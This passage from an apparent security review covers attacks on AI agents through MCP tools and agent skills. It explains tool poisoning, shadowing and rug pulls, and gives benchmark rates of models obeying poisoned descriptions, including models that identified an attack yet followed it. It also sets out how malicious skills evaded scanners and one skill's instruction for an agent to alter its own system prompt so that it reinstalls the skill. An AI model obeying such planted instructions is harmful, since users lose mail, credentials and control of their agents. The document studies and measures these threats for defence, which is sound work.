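A second experiment connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent e-mail and a malicious one with another fake addition tool. According to the fake tool's description, all e-mail had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent every message to that address, even when the user named a different recipient, and never called the malicious tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because one tool's description changes how the model uses another. The log would have shown only calls to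 the trusted e-mail tool, so a user would have had to read the inputs to those calls to notice the wrong address.

A web script has to run before it can interfere with other scripts on its page, but here the attack happened without the addition tool ever running. Limiting what the tool's code could do would not have prevented it.

The third technique was the rug pull, in which a server offers a harmless tool and changes it after the user approves it. If an MCP server changes only its code, the attack works much like the one through Polyfill.io, which changed in this way after it was sold. The server can also change a tool's description, which can start a shadowing attack on tools the user approved long before.

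Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in publicising these problems. Ten days later it launched a scanner for them (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Both experiments used servers the company had written itself, so they showed that the attacks could work but not that anyone was carrying them out. Willison, who had no product to sell, also considered the problem serious.

### How often models obeyed

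Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning on a larger scale in *MCPTox*. They took the descriptions of 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added a poisoned tool to each server's list, and gave 20 model configurations ordinary requests. They wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models. An attack counted as successful only if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools in the way the attacker wanted.

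| How the poisoned description worked | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| It altered an input to a tool the user had asked for, such as an e-mail's recipient | 46.7% |
| It matched the user's request, but directed the model to a different tool | 36.7% |
| It posed as a background rule, such as a "security check" before any file operation | 26.7% |

The first kind may have worked best because the model was still doing roughly what the user had asked. The average attack success rate across all models was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%. Models hardly ever recognised an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text.

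Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strong for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b, a small Chinese model, from 14.0% to 41.8% and caused similar jumps for the larger Qwen3 models. The evidence is weaker for model size, because with reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter version than the 8-billion one, and less often against the 235-billion version than the 32-billion one.

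The test recorded the calls a model requested but did not carry them out, so it did not measure actual theft. But it also counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool directly. That happened in 18.9% of the failures the researchers analysed, and it could also have been harmful with a real malicious server.

Those results describe models from 2025. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They combined the models with 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and ran 45 attacks on each combination. This time the agents actually made the calls, and a server the researchers controlled recorded any data that arrived. The researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring and security software, but they released their testing tool for others to check.

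The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests, but models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much harder to deceive than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so progress seems to depend on the developer. Claude Sonnet 5 still failed 10 times, and in 4 of those cases it identified the text as an attack and then followed its instructions.

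The planted secret reached the researchers' server in 255 cases, about 3% of the completed tests. This figure underestimates the danger because many of the other successful attacks sent their data to a fake tool that was not built to pass it on. The attacks also came from published research, so some models may have learned to recognise them during training, and a new attack could succeed more often.

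The difference between the two averages doesn't measure progress. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and attacks on it worked 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. Differences in set-up can evidently matter more than a year of development. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) found that tool poisoning succeeded 22.6% of the time on four older OpenAI models, and 38.7% of the time when the instructions were hidden in an image.

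The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, largely because it rejected any tool with the same name as an existing one. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner for suspicious wording, which caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

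They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library was supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its documentation told developers to treat MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's own software libraries said that protection against rug pulls should come from the application that reviews tool calls. Each position is defensible for a single component, but together they leave the model to provide most of the protection.

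### The copied e-mail tool

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. It had published an MCP server on GitHub but not yet on npm, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line that made the server send the package's author a blind copy of every e-mail an agent sent. Neither the user nor the recipient would have seen the extra address. Koi contacted the author, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* notes that copies already installed continued to forward mail.

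Other sources support Koi's basic facts. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, confirms the blind copies and the version in which they began, and lists Google's open-source security team as its source. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) agrees, although it credits Koi's researcher with the discovery. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

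Sources disagree about how long the author waited before releasing the malicious version. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and BeyondMachines wrote that the author had maintained this package for several months. But The Hacker News reports that the author uploaded it on September 15, two days before the malicious version. The OSV and Snyk entries don't give an upload date. The specific date is more credible than "months" and fits the download figures better.

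Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. Both figures could be right if the package was less than two weeks old when Koi exposed it.

Koi's estimate of the damage is much less certain. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 downloads were in active use, treated these as 300 organisations, and supposed that each sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen e-mails a day. It called these figures a guess. npm also counts downloads by automated systems that copy or scan packages, and publishing 16 versions within days may have attracted many of those. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* refers to 15,000 users, apparently by mistake, since the article also gives Koi's figure of 300, and 20% of 15,000 would be 3,000.

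If the package was only two days old when it turned malicious, its author had little time to earn anyone's trust. Users more likely trusted it because it carried Postmark's name and worked. The case then resembles the duplicate Upskillr plugin more than the sale of the long-established polyfill.io. Users who waited even two weeks before installing an unfamiliar package would have avoided the attack.

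### Flaws in a connector and a hosting service

Many early clients could connect only to local servers, so users installed mcp-remote, a program that linked those clients to remote ones. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a serious flaw in it. When mcp-remote connected to a malicious server, the server could reply with a crafted login address, and opening that address could run commands on the user's computer. The attack did not require the model to call a tool or read a tool's description. People had downloaded the package more than 437,000 times, but only those who connected to a hostile or hijacked server were in danger. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

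Smithery, a registry that also hosted MCP servers for their developers, had a flaw that could have affected far more people at once. Developers submitted a server's code with a settings file that named the folder to build it from, and Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the submitted project. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, named the folder above the project and obtained files from Smithery's build machine.

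One file contained a key for the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers. Smithery needed the key only to store software packages there, but anyone who held it could also run commands on the servers. The key gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers and the rest part of Smithery's own systems. GitGuardian showed on one server that an attacker could record incoming requests, including the keys users sent to reach other services.

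GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the key on June 14 and finished its repair on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The number of people at risk is unknown, because a server could have had anywhere from no users to thousands. An attacker could have reached all of them through a single break-in, as with a shared script host on the web.

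### Attacks that did not need to deceive a model

| Case | What made it possible | Did it depend on deceiving a model? | Known use against real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning and shadowing in Cursor | Instructions in a tool's description | Yes | None in these demonstrations |
| postmark-mcp | A copied package with one added line of code | No | Yes, but the number of victims is unknown |
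| mcp-remote | A program that trusted a server's login address | No | None reported at disclosure |
| Smithery | An unchecked folder name and a key with too much access | No | None found |

An agent using postmark-mcp passed messages to the e-mail tool as its user asked, and the tool's code then added the extra recipient. Even a model with perfect resistance to tool poisoning would not have prevented the theft, and an ordinary program that used the same package would have leaked its mail too. The agent may have made the theft harder to notice, since it could send many messages without anyone checking them.

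*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages offer to agents, supports the same conclusion. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models were usually better at resisting attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description. In one such test, the attack's average success rate fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks that relied on which tools were present still succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases.

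## Malicious and hijacked agent skills in 2026

The next wave of attacks on agents came through skills, which had few public catalogues before 2026. Vercel, a cloud company, launched an open registry called skills.sh on January 20, according to Truth in IT. OpenClaw, an agent formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, had its own skill marketplace, ClawHub. People connect OpenClaw to their e-mail, calendars and messages, and its skills have broad access to the computer it runs on. Criminals were publishing malicious skills on ClawHub before the end of January.

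### The first malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, and another 386 published over the next few days. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

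Koi sells protection against such skills, but other companies reported similar findings. OpenSourceMalware traced the malicious skills it found to a server address that also appears in Koi's analysis. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that ClawHub skills were spreading a password stealer. Unit 42 is a less independent check on Koi's findings, because Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's software.

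The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 supposed automatic updaters. Another 29 skills had names such as "clawhubb", to catch users who mistyped the name of ClawHub's software.

### How a skill does harm

Most of the ClawHavoc skills relied on persuading the user to install malware. Their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, with instructions for installing it. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and run it, which installed Atomic Stealer. This malware, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, steals saved passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick resembles the fake virus warning that readers of *The New York Times* saw in 2009, except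 that the request came from a tool the user had chosen. An agent that can run commands may also follow the instructions itself.

Other skills contained the harmful code themselves. Two offered a search of Polymarket, a betting site, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone used the search. Like the altered Browsealoud script, these skills still did their advertised job. A supposed weather skill read OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep their access keys, and sent the contents away.

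A skill can also do harm through its instructions alone, without installing malware. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a skill that presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokerages. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Browser extensions that inserted ads into web pages made money in a similar way, but money-radar's promotions appeared as the agent's own advice.

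Another skill, letssendit, instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet before a new token launched. The publisher could buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. An antivirus program has little to detect in either case.

### Scanners on the marketplaces

ClawHub responded to the February reports by having VirusTotal check its skills. It also added its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available between February and May. One had 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced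 that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

In June Trail of Bits, a security firm with no scanner of its own in the test, tried to defeat these systems. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes four openly malicious skills, three of which took less than an hour to devise and build. One passed both of ClawHub's scanners. The others passed Cisco's scanner and the three that skills.sh uses, from Gen, Socket and Snyk.

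Better scanners would catch those skills, but Trail of Bits doubts that scanning can ever be reliable. An attacker can run a published scanner privately and adjust a skill until it passes. Scanners that use a language model often read only part of a skill, because reading all of it costs more and can exceed what the model can handle. They also have trouble judging intent. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads a compiled library into another program, which would look alarming in a stranger's skill. Cisco's scanner gave it only low and medium warnings, apparently because the script included an explanation of why it was needed. One of the malicious Trail of Bits skills passed by including an explanation too.

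Nikiforakis and colleagues met the same problem with permissions for web scripts.

### The fake landing-page skill

All the scanners in that test examined a skill's files. On June 22 the security start-up AIR reported an experiment in which the harmful part was never in the skill's files.

AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, described as a tool for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of likes. The collection accepted it after a few days. Anyone who judged the skill by those stars was relying on approval people had given the collection before it included the skill. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

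The skill's instructions sent the agent to an outside page for help installing Stitch. The page's address resembled Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the real documentation, and the scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh marked the skill safe. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's e-mail address. The buyer of the fake Vonage ad in 2009 had made the same kind of switch after approval.

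AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody has independently confirmed either claim, and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. In a later post, AIR wrote that it had "seized control" of the agents, but collecting an e-mail address only shows that its script ran. Anything more a real attacker could have done would have depended on each agent's permissions.

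The method is much better supported than the numbers. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the traces on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill file, which was still online in September. Hoppe found no malicious code in the file. Apart from the false address, its instructions were what a careful author might write for a new tool: consult the current documentation, install what is missing, and don't bother the user with technicalities. A reviewer needed to know Google's real address to notice anything wrong.

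### Skills taken over through their repositories

Registries such as skills.sh list skills stored in their authors' repositories, usually on GitHub. Anyone who gains control of a repository can change the skill without changing its listing. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September post mainly about a different flaw, says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" in this way, affecting 134,000 agents.

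The takeovers were most likely a demonstration, although that wording suggests a crime wave. AIR presents them as something "we showed", alongside its own fake skill, and mentions no criminals or stolen data. If so, the 134,000 is an estimate of how many agents an attacker could have reached, and it comes from AIR alone. In the closest web precedent, Nikiforakis and colleagues bought lapsed script domains and counted the visitors they could have attacked.

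Criminals have also taken over repositories, on a smaller scale. In November AIR reported that attackers had used a stolen access token to add malware to 20 repositories belonging to a real developer. One of them, a programming tutorial, had 3,300 stars.

### Copied skills that later turned malicious

The largest criminal campaign of the summer did not need to take over anything, because its author copied a popular project. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened to the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool:

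- On July 2, someone registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, and copied the whole project.
- By July 5, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still harmless.
- On July 11, the attacker added a malicious set-up guide to them. The same day, they reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.
- On August 2, Vercel and GitHub removed them, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

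The main skill files described ordinary tasks. They referred the agent to the set-up guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide then directed it to download and run a program from the attacker's server. This program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys. Agents normally load a skill's files only when they are needed, and here that kept the harmful instructions out of the file that users were most likely to read.

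By August 2 the copied skills had more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, a figure that many headlines repeated. Zenity stresses that this figure combines the installs of every skill in the family and that the number of victims is unknown. Several skills had about 300,000 installs each. If most people installed the skills as a set, the total would represent only about 300,000 installations of the set, and one person or automated system could account for many of those. One skill showed 2,264 installs on July 5, three days after the attacker copied the project, so some installs may have been artificial. An installation did no harm if the agent never opened the set-up guide or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip.

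The theft did work, however, when Zenity ran the skills in a test environment. The attacker's server delivered the data-stealing program and collected what the program found. The attacker also uploaded two related packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Amazon's scanning service and an independent researcher reported the first in under two hours, and the same researcher reported the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. PyPI has had many years to attract people who check new packages, while skills.sh had existed for six months.

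The sequence resembles that of polyfill.io, which also worked normally for a while after Funnull bought it. Funnull had to buy a service with existing users, whereas this attacker gathered users in days by copying someone else's work.

Zenity presented the campaign and other findings at the Black Hat security conference. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the company found dozens of other dangerous skills, about 30% of which used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill with instructions for the agent to change its system prompt, the standing instructions it starts with, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Zenity sells agent security, and it used the presentation to promote a free tool that runs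 a skill in a sandbox and monitors its behavior. Such a test can find instructions that a file scanner misses, but on July 10 it would have found nothing wrong with the Paperclip skills' set-up guide.

### What counts as malicious

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from well under 1% to more than 10%, partly because the companies count different things. Snyk (2026) scanned nearly 4,000 skills and announced in February that it had found 1,467 "malicious payloads". *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports figures from the antivirus company ESET, which examined 900,000 skills in public repositories in the first half of the year.

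| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | Skills on ClawHub that delivered malware, opened a back door or stole data | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Snyk | Malicious payloads, which are not the same as malicious skills | 1,467 in nearly 4,000 skills |
| ESET | Skills it blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 of 900,000 (0.3%) |
| ESET | Skills it considered suspicious | Over 25,000 of 900,000 (2.8%) |

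Koi's percentage is high because one campaign flooded a small, new marketplace. ESET's covers a far larger collection, so it is probably a better guide to skills in general, though not to what people install. ESET's broader category also includes some tools with legitimate uses. One had features for testing a system's defences but could also steal credentials and keep long-term access to a machine.

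During the six months, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and its count of suspicious ones rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The total number of skills also grew quickly, so a randomly chosen skill may not have become more dangerous.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows up an earlier October post, for which the company had analysed 35,878 skills. That figure is the total analysed, not the number found to be malicious. Others had submitted the skills for checking, so the sample is a poor basis for estimating how common malicious skills are elsewhere.

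### Fake improvements in November

Copying an existing skill remained the simplest way to spread a malicious one. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, described a campaign called FakeGit whose AI-themed repositories peaked in April. One repository imitated a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000 stars. On November 26, AIR reported another campaign, TrojanPony, in which attackers had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills since July.

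The fake skills worked like the originals, but they also ran a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loaded a malicious file from the same folder, which disabled some Windows protections and installed a program that steals passwords. A scanner that treats signed programs as safe could easily miss the attack.

AIR counted 487 affected repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 413 of these were forks, which are one-click copies made by GitHub users, and that others were fake apps and a fake version of the game GTA VI. The figure therefore counts places where the malware was available, much as the polyfill.io totals counted addresses in web pages. Deleting the attacker's account did not delete the forks, so the malware can still spread.

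Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* found that one of the fake skills was still on skills.sh on November 29, three days after AIR's report, and that all three scanners had passed it. Trail of Bits had defeated the same scanners in June. In August, skills.sh had removed malicious skills within 12 hours of a direct report, so finding them took longer than removing them.

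## What scans of agent tool registries found

Researchers have scanned whole registries of MCP servers for weaknesses to learn what ordinary agent tools are like, since reports of attacks show only what criminals have tried. These studies are the closest counterpart to the web crawls that began in 2012. They mostly detect carelessness rather than malice, and their methods differ too much for their percentages to show a trend.

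### Registries in 2025

Hasan, Li and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025). They found general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026).

Marketplaces listed far more servers than that, but many listings were worthless. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces over 14 days. Removing placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code left about half of them, 8,060 servers and 341 clients. Some of the remaining servers were probably not MCP servers at all, since the paper reports that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year, and MCP itself was less than a year old.

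About 42% of the projects appeared on more than one marketplace, so users may still find a harmful server on one marketplace after another removes it.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 67,057 entries from six registries, counting a server once for each registry that listed it. They scanned the code behind four of the registries and found 833 vulnerable servers, with rates from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.4% on mcp.so. They checked 41 of the mcp.so cases by hand and confirmed 37.

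They also found listings that could be taken over the way abandoned script hosts can be on the web. Nearly all the servers on these four registries were stored on GitHub, which lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. For 212 listings, the owner's account was gone and its name was available. Another 304 pointed to renamed accounts. GitHub redirects links from the old name to the new one until someone else registers the old name and recreates the project there. Users who follow the old link then get that person's files.

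Together, these cases make up about 1% of the four registries' entries. Unlike the researchers who bought lapsed script domains in 2012, Li and Gao did not register any of the accounts, so nobody knows how many users an attacker could have reached.

### Tools that act

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected descriptions of 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an e-mail.

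Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. The growth came largely from general-purpose servers that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of the tools were action tools. Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers.

Download counts don't show how often agents call a tool, and automated systems may inflate them by downloading the same server every time they set up a new machine. The figures also leave out many remote servers, which users don't need to download. Even so, the trend suggests that a hijacked tool could do more damage in 2026 than in 2024, because more of the popular tools can change things as well as read them.

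### Servers on the open internet

The studies so far relied on listings and source code, but Padilla (2026) contacted running servers for *Exposed by Design*. Over four rounds in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them.

Of those 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access to their accounts. Some of these required a fixed key or token instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. Padilla counted completely open servers in only one round, when 106 of 464 let anyone call their tools without credentials.

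Many servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 that responded on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone by July 24. Padilla attributes this to test versions, developers' laptops going offline and hosting services that restart applications. A safety check of such a server may be useless within days.

Padilla's automated tests raised hundreds of alarms, and a manual review led to 68 vulnerability reports. In one case, a server that fetched web pages for agents could be made to contact its cloud provider's internal credential service. Padilla deliberately did not retrieve any credentials, so the evidence was a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a similar request.

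Padilla worked alone, and the 640 servers are a small part of the roughly 21,000 that the internet-scanning company Censys had counted in May. Padilla could not reach local servers, which may be the majority.

### The 2026 census

Kraishan carried out the most thorough study, collecting all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The source code was available for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched this code for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness, four of which Kraishan rated high-severity. It flagged 11.14% of the servers for at least one high-severity weakness.

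Kraishan then measured how often the scanner was wrong. For each of the seven classes with any findings, Kraishan inspected 42 flagged cases by hand. The most common weakness was unauthenticated network exposure, which the scanner reported for 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Of the 42 cases inspected, 30 were real, so the corrected share is

9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%

The same correction changes the other high-severity classes by very different amounts:

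| Weakness | Share flagged | Real cases out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Passing a user's access token on to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Letting input run as a command | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |

The fourth class, tool poisoning, had no findings. The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%, Kraishan's estimate of the percentage of servers with a high-severity weakness. Adding them is reasonable because few servers had more than one kind of weakness.

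Most of that 7.6% consists of servers that accept connections they should refuse. Some are open to any machine that can reach them over the network, and some have authentication switched off. Others let web pages from any origin read their responses, which gives up the protection of the same-origin policy. If a local server does this, a web page the user visits may be able to use its tools, even if whoever wrote the server had no hostile intent.

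The correction removes false alarms but does not add weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan also inspected 120 files without findings and found real problems in two. If those files were typical, the scanner would have missed problems in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are a reason to treat 7.6% as a minimum.

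One person made all these judgements, so nobody has tested whether a second reviewer would agree. The scanner matched text patterns in the code, so its results do not show whether an attacker could exploit a weakness. The scan did not cover a third of the registry's servers, mostly because their code was not available, and other registries may differ.

Other studies show how strongly the method affects the result. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, used several analysis programs and a much broader list of weaknesses, and found at least one weakness in 86% of 222 Python servers. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 server projects and report that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. A high rate of reported weaknesses can therefore come from a sensitive detector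 as well as from a dangerous registry.

### Changes under the same name

The registry records each version of a server, so Kraishan could also measure change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently at least once, by which Kraishan means that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. For most of these servers, the description had changed, which may often have been only to correct a mistake.

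The figure also leaves out servers with a single version. Silently changed servers make up about 17% of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and likewise found that most entries were stable. About 75% of servers did not change at all, and only 3.3% changed their description within 30 days. Just 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, and new servers changed most often.

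A more worrying group in the census is the 370 servers that moved to a different host but kept their registered name. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a routine move from a takeover. Either could affect users without warning. Clients that look up the name again will connect to the new host, while those that saved the old address will keep calling the old host, which a stranger might later acquire.

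Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of poor development practices. This comparison did not account for the amount of code, which strongly predicted findings elsewhere in the census, so some of the difference may reflect larger projects.

The most important changes, those to tool definitions, do not appear in the registry. A record contains a short description of the server, the packages to download, any remote addresses and the publication date. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. The definitions exist only in the server's code and in the list the server sends when a client connects. If the operator of a remote server adds hostile instructions to a tool's description, the registry entry stays the same. For a downloaded package,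 a new version shows that something changed, but not whether the tools did.

Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as they stood on one date. To test whether running servers changed their tools, Padilla requested the tool list twice, the second time after 30 seconds or after calling a tool. That would catch a server that changes its tools immediately, but not one that stays harmless for months first, as polyfill.io did after its sale.

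Scan results can also be outdated. Bharti, who runs a scanner that evaluates servers by their registry descriptions, found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts applied to text that was no longer published. In about half of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner evaluated it.

### Little sign of tool poisoning

Tool poisoning has received more attention than any other attack on MCP, but studies disagree about whether it occurs in public registries:

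| Study | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Signs of tool poisoning | 5.5% of 1,899 servers |
| Li and Gao | Suspicious wording in tool descriptions | 18 servers |
| Padilla | Several automated signs of tool poisoning | 47 of 414 servers |
| Kraishan | Hidden instructions like those in published attacks | 0 of 14,353 servers |

Li and Gao read the 18 descriptions they had flagged and found that most came from demonstrations, including a server built to teach people about vulnerabilities. Others appeared honest, such as an e-mail tool's description that emphasised an instruction to call a second tool that removes messages from the inbox once they have been dealt with. A scanner can easily mistake this for an attack because the tool's author, like an attacker, was trying to direct the model. Padilla's count may include similar cases, because it comes from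 automated tests that looked for suspicious phrases, among other signs.

Kraishan found no overt tool poisoning among 14,353 servers and calculates, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.027% contain it. This bound is probably too low, because the scanner searched tool definitions for poisoning and had recovered definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. The same formula applied to 4,238 gives about 0.09%. The hand check did not show how well the scanner detects poisoning, since there were no flagged cases to inspect. The scanner could also have missed disguised instructions, and it had no access to descriptions that a remote server sends only to selected users.

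Even at the higher bound, openly poisoned tools seem very rare in the official registry. Criminals have had simpler options, such as adding a line of code, as in postmark-mcp, or writing a skill, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

### Stars as a sign of safety

Users who can't read a server's code often judge it by its GitHub stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of weaknesses. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings (7.5%) and the second-least popular tenth had the highest (18.6%), but there was no steady trend in between.

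Popular servers tend to have more code, which gives a scanner more to find. In a comparison that accounted for size, age and several other features, the more popular a server was, the lower its odds of a high-severity finding. A server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. But popularity and the other features together explained little about which servers had weaknesses.

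These comparisons used uncorrected findings, roughly a third of which were probably false alarms. Random errors can hide a real relationship, so popularity may be a somewhat better sign of safety than the results suggest. Stars are still a poor guide for choosing between two ordinary servers, especially since half of those scanned had one star or none. The census also measured weaknesses in code, not whether authors were dishonest, and attackers can borrow a popular project's stars, as AIR did with its landing-page skill.

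### The missing inclusion graph

All these scans count servers, and most weight an obscure server the same as a popular one. This can be misleading. Suspicious domains were rare in Ikram and colleagues' web crawl, but they reached most of the sites. The 7.6% of servers with a high-severity weakness could likewise affect very few users or nearly all of them.

Researchers would need an inclusion graph to see which agents load which tools. A crawler can build this kind of graph for web scripts because a site sends its script tags to anyone who opens the page. An agent's list of tools usually sits in a settings file on a private computer or in a company's account, and no public crawl covers those lists.

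Tools loaded together can interfere with one another. Li and Gao connected the coding agent Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called "send_email". Cursor always called the tool from the server listed first in its settings, even when the model had chosen the other. Only users who have both servers face this risk, and no registry can show how many do.

Stein's download figures show how popular individual servers are, which is one part of the graph. Servers that established companies publish for their own products accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads, though they offered fewer than 5% of the tools. Agent tools therefore seem to be concentrated among a few providers, much like web scripts. But two servers with a million downloads each could have the same users or entirely different ones, and the figures don't show which.

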